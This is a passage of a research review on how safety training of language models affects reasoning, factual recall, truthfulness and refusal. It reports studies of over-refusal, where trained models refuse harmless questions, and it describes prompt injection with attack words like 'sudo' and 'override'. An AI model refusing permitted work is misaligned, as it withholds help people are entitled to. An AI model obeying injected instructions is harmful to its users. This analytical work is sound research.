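Safety examples often come from people or from another model, so their style of reasoning differs from that of the model being trained. Xie and colleagues suspected that imitating this unfamiliar style does most of the damage. Their method, distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), has the model rewrite each example's reasoning and refusal in its own words. A filter rejects rewrites that are too long or that comment on the rewriting task, and the original text takes their place. The model then trains on the result. This table gives the average accuracy of s1.1-7B on four reasoning tests, which was 57.8% before safety training:

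| Safety dataset | Trained on the original text | Trained on the rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss from DirectRefusal, more than half of the loss from R1-ACT and little of the loss from STAR-1. In another test with 600 DirectRefusal examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the share of rewritten examples grew from 0% to 100%. Models whose answers stayed closer to the original model's kept more of their accuracy.

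Xie and colleagues avoided the loss entirely by combining rewritten data with QLoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Average accuracy was then 59.2% and the safety score 98.7%. QLoRA with the original text also preserved accuracy but did not make the model safer. However, training only a few weights does not reliably prevent such losses. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues used a similar method, it often reduced general ability more than ordinary training did.

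Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that matching the style is not enough. They compared a small model's choice of tokens with and without a safety instruction. The choices differed most in the first ten tokens of the answer and much less after the thirtieth, which suggests that the model decides early whether to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning gives every token in a long refusal equal weight, so a lot of the training goes into text that has little to do with this decision.

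Fu and colleagues instead train the model on answers it writes itself. A fixed copy of the model, with a safety instruction in its context, supplies a target for each token in those answers. The weights hardly change where the two versions already agree. Across five models, this gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on fixed examples, with the largest gains in the smallest models.

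Another approach changes the gradients. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use reinforcement learning, but with another language model in place of human raters. This second model scores answers to harmful requests on four points:

- whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety
- whether the reasoning and the answer are free of harmful content
- whether they agree with each other
- whether the refusal offers useful advice

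The model also practises mathematics, coding and other tasks with answers that can be checked. Whenever the safety and reasoning gradients conflict, SAVeR² corrects the safety gradient:

corrected g_safety = g_safety − [(g_safety · g_reasoning) ÷ (g_reasoning · g_reasoning)] × g_reasoning.

The correction removes the part of the safety update that would make reasoning worse. The rest does not affect reasoning under the small-step approximation, though larger steps can still do some harm.

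| Model size, in weights | Average of five general tests, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94% → 47.39% | 41.41% → 40.02% |
| 7 billion | 65.50% → 64.82% | 48.62% → 50.41% |
| 14 billion | 73.35% → 73.84% | 67.65% → 64.55% |
| 671 billion | not reported | 86.63% → 85.29% |

The averages hardly changed, so a large safety tax is not inevitable, but some individual scores fell. The 7-billion-weight model lost 6 points on one coding test, and three of the four models lost between 1 and 3 points on MMLU, the test here that depends most on knowledge. The correction protects only what the reasoning gradient represents, so a model can become better at mathematics and still recall fewer names and dates.

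SAVeR² can also cause false refusals. When the training data included no harmless requests, the 7-billion-weight model refused an average of 48% of the harmless questions in three tests, compared with 5% before safety training. Adding harmless requests reduced the average to 22%.

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) also restricts safety updates to directions that preserve performance on general tasks, and reports no loss of general accuracy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together and not assuming that a loss is unavoidable. The large losses in the reasoning studies seem avoidable. The evidence that losses of a few points in knowledge can be avoided is weaker, because few of these studies test knowledge on its own.

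Even a test with many knowledge questions can be misleading. MMLU-Pro, one of the four tests that Xie and colleagues used, has up to ten options per question, so guessing scores about 10%. After ordinary training on R1-ACT, the model scored 4.3%. A model that had forgotten everything but still picked an option should have scored higher, so many of the tested model's responses probably contained no usable answer.

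### Short factual questions after safety training

Sun, Zhang and colleagues included SimpleQA in their tests, which requires the model to produce a fact rather than pick it from a list. They trained two models on 10,000 safety examples, first by imitation and then by teaching the models to prefer the better of two answers. They also tried two remedies. One mixed in 10,000 general examples, and the other removed the part of each safety gradient that overlapped with gradients from a small set of general examples.

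| Version of the model | Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleQA | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B, SimpleQA | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 3.33% | 73.50% | 1.90% | 71.07% |
| After safety training | 0.53% | 72.14% | 0.28% | 69.00% |
| With general examples mixed in | 3.49% | 70.86% | 4.05% | 66.71% |
| With corrected gradients | 3.03% | 70.64% | 3.28% | 70.00% |

Both models gave about 85% fewer correct answers to SimpleQA after safety training, while their MMLU scores fell by only 1 to 2 points. If training had erased the facts from the weights, MMLU scores would probably have fallen more. The models may have failed to recall facts they still store, since models often recognize facts in multiple-choice questions that they cannot produce themselves. They may also have refused or abstained more often, which is an option on SimpleQA but less natural when a model has to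 pick a letter.

The results with general examples suggest that scores changed because the models answered more or less often. Llama 3.1 8B gave more than twice as many correct answers to SimpleQA as it had before safety training, although its MMLU score was the lowest of the four. It probably attempted more questions, since it is unlikely to have learned so many obscure facts from general conversations. Accuracy scores alone cannot confirm this, and both models knew so few of the answers that even the best scores are close to zero.

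Safety training typically changes scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only slightly. In *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), it changed the MMLU scores of four models with 2 to 8 billion weights by −3.15 to +0.69 points. The same training raised their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 9 to 14 points.

*Safe Transformer* (2026) reports a somewhat larger drop in performance, about 4.5 points on MMLU, after adding a safety component inside a small model. The component is a bottleneck that information has to pass through on its way to the answer, and the paper suggests that some factual recall was lost there. But the training data also covered a narrow range of material, which could have caused the same drop.

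Questions about public opinion provide stronger evidence that training can make a model withhold knowledge without destroying it. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) compared 26 models' answers with surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They tested versions of OLMo-32B from three successive stages of post-training. Its refusal rate on 29 sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% and then 36%. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the survey average.

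Zahraei and colleagues also examined which answer the models leaned towards internally when they refused. Across the models, these suppressed answers were slightly closer to the surveys than the answers the models gave freely (0.718 versus 0.690). The models evidently had usable information on many of the questions they refused. However, the refused and answered questions may have differed in difficulty, and the average difference did not hold up on a broader set of 222 questions. Survey opinions also differ from names and dates, which a model has to recall exactly.

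### Where the facts are stored after training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in where models store facts. They gave each model pairs of statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and had it judge whether each was true. They then ran the model on the false statement again, but replaced the hidden state of one token at one layer with the corresponding one from the true statement. If this pushed the model's judgment towards "true", that position carried relevant information. They repeated this for every token and layer to map where the knowledge was.

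For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps before and after post-training had correlations between 0.98 and 1.00 on seven sets of statements, where 1 means an identical pattern. Results for a Mistral model were similar. These correlations may overstate the similarity, because Du and colleagues set all weak effects to zero, so positions that matter neither before nor after post-training count as agreement. But the largest effects also appeared in nearly the same places.

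Du and colleagues next moved hidden states between versions of the same model from before and after post-training. States from the earlier version almost always worked in the later one, but states from the later version often failed in the earlier one. Post-training apparently kept the old representations of facts and added new ones. The direction that separates true statements from false ones also stayed much the same, but the direction for refusal changed considerably.

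This is good evidence against the idea that post-training generally erases facts or moves them elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether the model can still recall them when asked an ordinary question. To judge "The city of Paris is in France", the model has to recognize a fact that is already in the prompt, whereas a question like "Which country is Paris in?" requires it to produce the fact. Post-training could disturb a later step of recall without changing where the fact is stored. The study also covers post-training as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of safety training from that of learning to follow instructions. The facts tested were simple, such as which country a city is in, and may be more robust than obscure ones.

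### Training against prompt injection

Security training is a clearer example of how one score can combine refusals with other losses. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes, such as an instruction on a web page to ignore the user. StruQ and SecAlign train models to resist this. StruQ separates the prompt into a slot for instructions and a slot for data, and teaches the model to follow only instructions in the first slot. SecAlign builds on this by training the model to prefer a safe answer over one that obeys the attacker.

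Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested both defenses on Llama 3 and Mistral in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. They argue that the models learned to react to superficial features of the attacks in their training data, such as where an instruction appears.

Injected instructions often come late in a prompt. To test whether the models had learned to refuse anything that comes late, Li and colleagues put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. On MMLU, Llama 3 trained with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Mistral trained with SecAlign refused 1.1% of the first and 89.6% of the second.

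For Llama 3, part of this effect may be the defense working as intended, since StruQ trains models not to follow instructions found in data and Llama 3's prompt put the second question in a separate input slot. But Mistral showed the effect too, even though it received both questions in the same slot. In another test, Li and colleagues gave Mistral five questions at a time. The original model kept answering throughout, while the one trained with StruQ answered far less often from the second question on.

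The paper also tested words that are common in attacks, such as "sudo" and "override". Its headline figure, an increase in false refusals of up to 50%, comes from an external filter, not a retrained model. With three such words in a harmless prompt, the rate for Llama 3 rose from 0.7% to 12.4% after StruQ and from 0% to 15.9% after SecAlign. The rate for Mistral rose by 4 percentage points after StruQ and did not rise after SecAlign. The test had only 113 prompts with these words. The models had to say whether each prompt was an attack, not answer it, so the test shows a change in judgment that might not lead to refusals in ordinary use.

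The evidence that topic has an effect is weaker. Li and colleagues suggest that the trained models do worse on subjects missing from the security data, but they did not compare familiar subjects with unfamiliar ones. They report lower average accuracy on three academic tests, supposedly from single-question prompts. However, five of the six averages match those from the position experiment, so they may not be separate evidence.

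The MMLU results can be split into refusals and wrong answers with the accuracy identity, by dividing the share of correct answers by the share of questions attempted:

| Model and security training | Correct | Refused | Accuracy on attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, none | 65.0% | 2.2% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 32.5% | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 42.2% | 18.8% | 52.0% |
| Mistral, none | 47.0% | 2.5% | 48.2% |
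| Mistral, StruQ | 24.5% | 32.3% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.7% |

StruQ halved Llama 3's score, almost entirely through refusals. If accuracy on attempted questions had stayed at 66.5%, attempting only 52% of the questions would have produced a score of 34.6%, close to the actual 32.5%. Refusals explain much less of the loss from SecAlign. Refusals alone would have reduced Llama 3's score to 54.0%, but it fell to 42.2%. For Mistral, refusals leave 8 points of the loss from StruQ and 9 points of the loss from SecAlign unexplained.

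This calculation assumes that refused questions were counted as wrong and were of average difficulty. The second assumption is reasonable because Li and colleagues paired the questions at random and the models mostly refused whichever came second. The researchers also counted any response without a recognizable answer as a refusal, so the refusal column includes some incomplete answers.

On the first question of each pair, the original Mistral model got 45.5% right, compared with 29.9% after StruQ and 30.8% after SecAlign. Refusals explain little of this loss, since both trained versions refused less than 3% of these questions. Random guessing among four options would score 25%.

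That does not prove that Mistral had lost the facts. According to the paper's appendix, the original models were tested with one question per prompt and the trained models with two. Some of the loss may come from handling two questions at once. Li and colleagues write that the trained models handle the same questions correctly when each is asked alone, which would mean that the knowledge survived, but they give no separate scores to support this.

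Shorter answers are another possible cause. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 wrote much shorter outputs on MMLU and GPQA after StruQ training, and they suggest that the training cuts off reasoning. This could make the model miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly. However, refusals explain nearly all of this model's loss on MMLU, and because refusals are usually short, they may also explain the shorter outputs. To test this explanation, researchers would need to compare the lengths of attempted answers only, especially for SecAlign and Mistral, where accuracy on attempted questions fell the most.

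## Whether refusal and hallucination share parts of the network

Test scores after safety training often don't show whether a model is withholding a fact or failing to recall it. Some researchers have therefore looked inside the network for a direct link between refusal and hallucination. If the same components produced both, strengthening refusal might also make a model state more falsehoods, as the third part of the claim requires.

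In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that making a model more truthful also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. They traced this to attention heads that seem to support both false answers and refusals. People who think that safety checks harm factual accuracy often cite this study.

### Steering a model towards the truth

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on wrong answers to TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. This gave them a direction for false answers, and they shifted the model's hidden states along or against it at several strengths.

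When the model was pushed most strongly towards truthful answers, its TruthfulQA score rose from 14.4 to 26.1, but it largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Two existing methods for making models more truthful, ITI and TruthX, also weakened refusal.

The smaller pushes do not show a steady trade-off between truthfulness and refusal. The first step towards the truth slightly lowered the TruthfulQA score, to 13.8, and the second raised it to 15.6. Refusal barely changed at either step, then weakened sharply at the third, when the score reached 20.2. Because refusing is a yes-or-no outcome, it may hold until the push passes some threshold. But a strong push can also disrupt a model in general, and some of the steered model's sample answers begin with garbled phrases such as "I'm'd be happy".

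The steered model's answers were not always truthful, either. The paper illustrates the trade-off with a sensitive question about crime rates, which the original model refuses to answer. The steered model's answer, labelled as truthful, gives six rates and attributes them to the FBI. All six have the digits 44 just before the decimal point, so the model very probably hallucinated them.

TruthfulQA is also a poor measure of recall. One of its questions is how long to wait before reporting a missing person. A model was probably trained on both the myth and the correction, so its score depends largely on which one it tends to repeat, and is little evidence of whether it can produce a name or a date. The scores also depend heavily on the scoring method or the choice of questions, since the unsteered model scores 14.4 in one table and 34.8 in another table of the same paper.

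Mahmoud and colleagues also tested ITI on three sizes of Llama 2 and say the results show the same trend. However, they report how often the steered models complied with harmful requests but not how often the unsteered models did, so the results do not show how much ITI changed refusal in those models. The compliance rates also follow no clear pattern with model size.

### How the study finds shared heads

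To find heads that support false answers, Mahmoud and colleagues gave the model a question with a true and a false option, switched off one attention head at a time, and measured how the probability of each option changed. A head's support for an option is

support = log P(option, head on) − log P(option, head off),

and its hallucination score is

score = support for the false option − support for the true option.

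Suppose the model gives the false option a probability of 60% and the true option 40% when a head is on, and the reverse when it is off. The head's support is about +0.4 for the false option and −0.4 for the true one, so its score is about +0.8. A head with a positive score is called a "hallucination head", while one with a negative score supports the true answer.

They looked for refusal heads in the same way, with a refusal and a harmful reply as the two options. The hallucination heads were most active in the middle and later layers. Steering towards the truth weakened both the hallucination and refusal heads, and strengthened some heads that support true answers.

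Mahmoud and colleagues call the overlap between the two groups "notable", but they do not say how many heads it includes or how many they would expect by chance. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. For two unrelated lists of heads,

expected overlap = length of list A × length of list B ÷ 1,024.

Mahmoud and colleagues selected 20 shared heads for a further experiment. That number is hard to interpret without the lengths of the two lists, because two lists of 143 heads each would share about 20 by chance.

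The question format could also have created some overlap. In both searches, the model had to reply with only the letter A or B, and some heads may simply help turn the selected option into a letter. Such a head would look like a hallucination head when the model selects the myth, and like a refusal head when it selects the option to refuse a harmful request.

Another problem is that all 157 harmful requests used in the search for refusal heads were ones the model had stopped refusing when steered towards the truth. This selection favours heads that respond to the steering and leaves out requests where truthfulness and refusal did not conflict.

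Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether the shared heads affect refusal by interfering with the 20 selected heads. The model then refused far fewer harmful requests. This is good evidence that the heads contribute to refusal, although a comparison with 20 random heads would make it stronger. They did not report whether the same change made the model's factual answers more accurate, as we would expect if refusal and hallucination shared a mechanism.

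### The missing test

Testing the claim about safety checks requires strengthening refusal and then measuring factual accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues mostly did the opposite, changing truthfulness and measuring refusal. Even if changing truthfulness affects refusal, strengthening refusal may not affect factual accuracy.

One setting comes closer to the missing test. When Mahmoud and colleagues pushed the model one step towards hallucination, its TruthfulQA score fell to 10.7. It refused about three more harmful requests out of roughly 500 in one of the two safety tests, and the other showed no change. The model already refused almost everything harmful, so refusals had little room to increase. Even a clear result would have shown only that more hallucination strengthens refusal, which isn't the direction in question.

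The abstract in the 2026 conference version of Mahmoud and colleagues' paper claims more than these experiments show. It describes the shared components as "leading alignment methods to suppress factual knowledge unintentionally". Alignment methods here include safety training, but the study never compares a model before and after safety training. In the limitations section, Mahmoud and colleagues call for more research on how different alignment methods affect the suppression of knowledge. They also conclude that suppressing refusal-related information reduces truthfulness, although in their steering experiments, weaker refusal came with higher truthfulness.

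Studies that do add safety training give mixed results. In *Addition by Subtraction*, TruthfulQA scores rose, whereas a simple trade-off would lower them. In the study by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, correct answers on SimpleQA fell sharply, but this may be because the models declined to answer more often. Neither study looked for shared heads, so neither directly tests the proposed mechanism.

### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

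Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can also weaken its refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to refusal and hallucination sharing attention heads, so that training which reduces false answers also weakens refusal. Their proposed fix tries to separate refusal from hallucination.

They used a sparse autoencoder to split the outputs of the shared heads into simpler features. They identified the features associated with refusal from about 200 harmful requests with refusals, and those associated with hallucination from 500 commonsense questions with wrong answers. They dropped the features that appeared in both groups and treated the remaining refusal features as a protected space. At each training step, they removed the part of the gradient that lay in this space. This correction protects refusal from other training, while SAVeR² uses a similar one to protect reasoning from safety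 training.

The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training on harmless commonsense questions:

| Version of the model | Average of seven tests | TruthfulQA | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.2% | 34.8% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.7% | 34.6% | 9.2% |
| Fine-tuning a few added weights | 76.4% | 33.2% | 2.9% |
| Fine-tuning with refusal protected | 75.1% | 36.5% | 0.6% |

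The paper reports an average of 56.15% for ordinary fine-tuning, but the seven scores average 68.7%. The gain over ordinary fine-tuning is therefore about 6 points, not about 19 as reported.

The method protected refusal with little loss on the other tests. When Mahmoud and colleagues protected random features instead, the model answered 3.1% of the harmful requests, so the choice of features matters. But they did not compare their method with one that protects all the refusal features, including those shared with hallucination. The results therefore don't show that separating refusal from hallucination was necessary.

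The TruthfulQA scores do not fit well with the idea that refusal and truthfulness must trade off. Both refusal and truthfulness declined after both kinds of unprotected fine-tuning, though truthfulness fell only slightly. With refusal protected, truthfulness was slightly higher than before training. Qwen2.5-7B, the second model in this part of the study, also improved with protection, from 47.3% to 49.3%. These differences are small, but they suggest that a model can keep its refusals without becoming less truthful.

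### Evidence from other models

No published study appears to have repeated the head analysis. The nearest thing to a wider test is *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), which applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It steered the models to hallucinate less, refuse less or show less bias, and measured the side effects on 18 sets of questions.

Successful steering against hallucination usually had few side effects. In one notable exception, Llama 3.1 8B became more willing to comply with harmful requests. That case involved answers that conflicted with a supplied text, so it is weak evidence about stored facts. Steering hardly improved Gemma's and Qwen's answers to factual questions from Wikipedia, but two methods raised Llama's accuracy by roughly half.

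Side effects may depend largely on the strength of the intervention. Siu and colleagues normally rejected any setting that changed the model's response to ordinary requests too much. Without this filter, steering against hallucination or refusal worked better, but its side effects often more than doubled. This suggests that some of the damage to refusal in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues may have come from the strength of the intervention rather than from a special link between refusal and truthfulness.

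Siu and colleagues also did not push the models towards refusal, which would have been the most important test of the claim. They left this out because earlier research had found that it makes a model refuse everything. A better test would use a push too weak to cause blanket refusal, and count false answers and refusals separately.

Other research suggests the opposite of what Mahmoud and colleagues concluded. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied neurons, the individual units inside a model's MLPs. In six models, they compared questions that a model answered correctly ten times out of ten with questions that it got wrong every time. Fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict many hallucinations. On new trivia questions, classifiers based on these neurons were right 70–84% of the time, compared with 56–68% for classifiers based on randomly chosen neurons.

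When Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons, the models generally became more compliant. They more often accepted false premises, trusted misleading text, abandoned correct answers when challenged and went along with harmful requests. Weakening the neurons generally had the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues conclude that hallucination is partly a form of over-compliance, in which a model gives an answer because the user wants one. If so, a check that made a model less compliant might reduce hallucination.

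The two studies may conflict because they define hallucination differently. Mahmoud and colleagues steered models with common myths, while Gao and colleagues used wrong answers to trivia questions. The studies also examined different model components. Neither result can be extended to every false answer.

Gao and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that safety training creates the components behind hallucination. Classifiers built from the chat models still worked on the same models before post-training, and post-training had mostly changed the weights of the selected neurons less than those of other neurons. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the overlap they found is a by-product of aggressive alignment, but they did not check whether it existed before alignment.

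Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, retested the neuron findings in two small models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They confirmed that a few neurons can help predict hallucinations. However, 19 of the 22 neurons they selected in Gemma behaved very similarly to neurons the method had not selected. The selection was therefore partly arbitrary, and repeating it on resampled data often produced a different set.

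The neurons also had little effect on factual answers. Switching off nine of them in Gemma lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. If the nine neurons mainly caused false answers, switching them off might have raised accuracy. But Cavus and colleagues counted abstentions as incorrect, so the model may have abstained more often.

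Their study gives an example of a stronger test of overlap. It selected 10 neurons using trivia questions and 8 using biomedical questions, and four neurons were in both sets. An overlap that large is almost impossible by chance when there are 348,160 neurons to choose from. The same kind of calculation for the attention heads would help show whether refusal and hallucination share more of them than two unrelated behaviors would.

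### Why training to abstain misses familiar falsehoods

Training a model to decline would not stop every false answer, even if refusal and hallucination were easy to separate. One common method trains the model on questions it gets wrong, paired with replies such as "I don't know". Researchers call this "refusal tuning", although it teaches abstention rather than safety refusal.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that its success depends on where a false answer comes from. In what they call an unassociated hallucination, a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. In an associated hallucination, a model that knows a lot about Barack Obama may say that he was born in Chicago, because his name often appears with that city.

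The study tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, both without instruction training, on 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. It sorted the false answers by blocking attention to the person's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, the model was relying heavily on the name, and the study labelled the hallucination "associated".

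The model produced associated hallucinations through almost the same internal steps as correct recall, with attention carrying a lot of information from the name to the end of the question. The similarity in attention partly results from how the labels were defined, but separate experiments on other hidden states led to the same conclusion. In unassociated hallucinations, much less information from the name reached the answer.

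This difference explains why abstention is easier to learn in some cases. When little information arrives from the name, the hidden states at the end of different questions stay fairly similar, so training can link "I don't know" to one common pattern. When a model recalls something, the hidden states differ from person to person, whether the answer is right or wrong. A signal that the person is familiar doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones either, because Obama is familiar in both cases.

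Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to abstain on 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, the model abstained for 82% of the unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of the associated ones. It also abstained on 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, about the same rate as for associated hallucinations.

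Training on associated hallucinations also worked badly, with the model abstaining on only 33% of new associated hallucinations and 23.5% of unassociated ones. More such examples might help, but their overlap with correct recall gives the model little to learn from.

Associated hallucinations matter most for well-known people. Among the most popular third of subjects, Llama answered 52% of the questions correctly, gave associated hallucinations for 14% and gave unassociated ones for 34%. If the abstention rates from the first experiment also apply to this group, the effect of the training on 100 questions would be:

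| Type of answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 37 |
| Associated hallucination | 14 | 10 |
| Unassociated hallucination | 34 | 6 |
| Abstention | 0 | 47 |

The number of false answers would fall from 48 to 16, and accuracy on attempted questions would rise from 52% to about 69%. But the model would give 15 fewer correct answers, and most of the remaining false answers would be associated hallucinations, which are also the hardest to detect. A classifier using the model's last hidden state had an AUROC of 0.93 for unassociated hallucinations and only 0.69 for associated ones.

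Safety training might have a similar effect if it also makes a model abstain more, as the shared direction found by Son and colleagues suggests. However, Cheang and colleagues did not test safety refusals, and their questions covered only four kinds of fact.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied the role of associations more directly by inventing 20,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They controlled how often a surname determined an attribute, much as a surname ending in "-kov" might suggest a birthplace in Russia. They trained models with 100 million to 1 billion weights to answer questions about known people and to reply "I don't know" about unknown ones.

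As surnames became more strongly linked to particular attributes, the models abstained less often on unknown people and recalled fewer facts about known ones. Larger models did no better. The typical attribute for a surname may have competed with the person's real one, which would lead the models to give a plausible but false guess instead of the specific fact.

Wang and colleagues say that refusal tuning "suppresses knowledge retrieval" under these conditions. Their results do not establish this, because every model in the comparison had the same kind of abstention training and only the strength of the association changed. The associations alone could have reduced recall. To measure the effect of abstention training, the researchers would have to compare models trained with and without it at each association strength.

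The problem also occurs in larger models and with questions about real facts. Wang and colleagues gave SimpleQA questions to four larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. The more often the names in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, the more confident and consistent the model's answers were, even when they were wrong. Training a model to abstain when it is unsure will prevent few of these errors, because the model shows little uncertainty when it makes them.

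## Answers kept general by training

A model can recall a fact but leave it out because training rewarded more general answers. Developers sometimes intend this, to keep dangerous details out of otherwise helpful answers. It can also be a side effect of training on people's preferences between answers.

### Safe-completions

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show that a small change in wording could determine which the model did. They asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, what current, battery and wiring would ignite a firework composition from a distance. o3 gave a full answer with figures when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

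OpenAI's newer method, which it used for GPT-5, judges the safety of the answer rather than the user's apparent intent. The model first learns from examples to choose one of three responses:

- a full answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe-completion, which gives high-level guidance without working details, if the policy restricts the subject but does not forbid it
- a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives, if even partial help would be unsafe

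Reinforcement learning then refines this behavior. For each answer, the reward is

r = h × s.

The safety score s runs from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. It is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly, for example by suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal. Some invented scores show what this rewards:

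| Invented case | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky question, full detail | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Risky question, high-level answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Risky question, bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Harmless question, full detail | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Harmless question, high-level answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Harmless question, full detail wrongly graded as risky | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

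The high-level answer scores highest on a risky question, and the full answer does on a harmless one. Training should therefore make answers to harmless questions vaguer only if the grader makes mistakes like the one in the last row.

In the Tokyo example, the grader would have to treat the word "sarin" as dangerous. That seems unlikely under OpenAI's updated policy, where the test is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Naming a chemical from a famous news story hardly lowers that barrier. A question about car thieves' most effective tactics is more borderline, and the policy allows only a broad overview of well-known methods.

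Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Another model graded each answer as safe or unsafe and gave the safe ones a helpfulness score from 1 (a bare refusal) to 4 (a full answer).

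In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made the model safer on dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful ends, and left safety on other requests about the same. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use requests and by more than a point on malicious ones, where the model offered alternatives instead of only refusing. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 percentage points on malicious ones, and it was also more helpful.

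On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the safe-completion version in the controlled experiment gained about half a point in helpfulness without becoming less safe. A grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to these prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior:

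| Model | Answers judged safe | Answers judged more helpful than the other model's |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

None of these figures measures how much detail the answers lost. The automatic helpfulness score can rise while answers become less specific, because it leaves out unsafe answers. For example, if a refusal-trained model receives ten dual-use questions, it might answer four in full, which the grader marks as unsafe, and refuse the other six. Only the refusals count towards its average helpfulness, which is 1. A model that gives a high-level answer to all ten might average 3, although four users now get less detail. If that detail was dangerous, the method has worked as intended, but the score would be the same if the detail was harmless.

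Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless prompts, which suggests no large loss of detail. However, these prompts were all safety-related, and a four-point scale may not register one missing name or date. Yuan and colleagues did not count the facts in each answer or test ordinary factual questions. No published study appears to have measured how much detail safe-completion training removes from harmless answers.

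Yuan and colleagues cover only models up to GPT-5, so it is also unclear how OpenAI's later models balance detail and safety. The general approach has spread, though, and Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic reported a similar preference for helpful answers within its policy when it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes growing research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the model's refusals but steers the model to make them more constructive.

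### Why preference training favors typical answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model usually learns to predict people's ratings and then scores the main model's answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this process favors familiar text, because people tend to like text that is easy to process and to find it more truthful. They call this typicality bias and describe the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

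reward(x, y) = true quality(x, y) + α × log P(y | x) + noise.

P(y | x) is the probability that the model would have given this answer before post-training, and is used to measure how typical the answer is. If α is positive, typical answers get a bonus regardless of their quality.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two models supplied the probabilities.

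Training of this kind also penalizes a model for moving too far from its original behavior. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best possible result of training is

P_new(y | x) ∝ P(y | x)^γ × e^(true quality(x, y) ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β.

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Among equally good answers, the quality term is the same for all of them, so only the exponent γ changes their relative probabilities. Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1, which makes the likeliest answers likelier still. Here is an invented case with three equally good answers:

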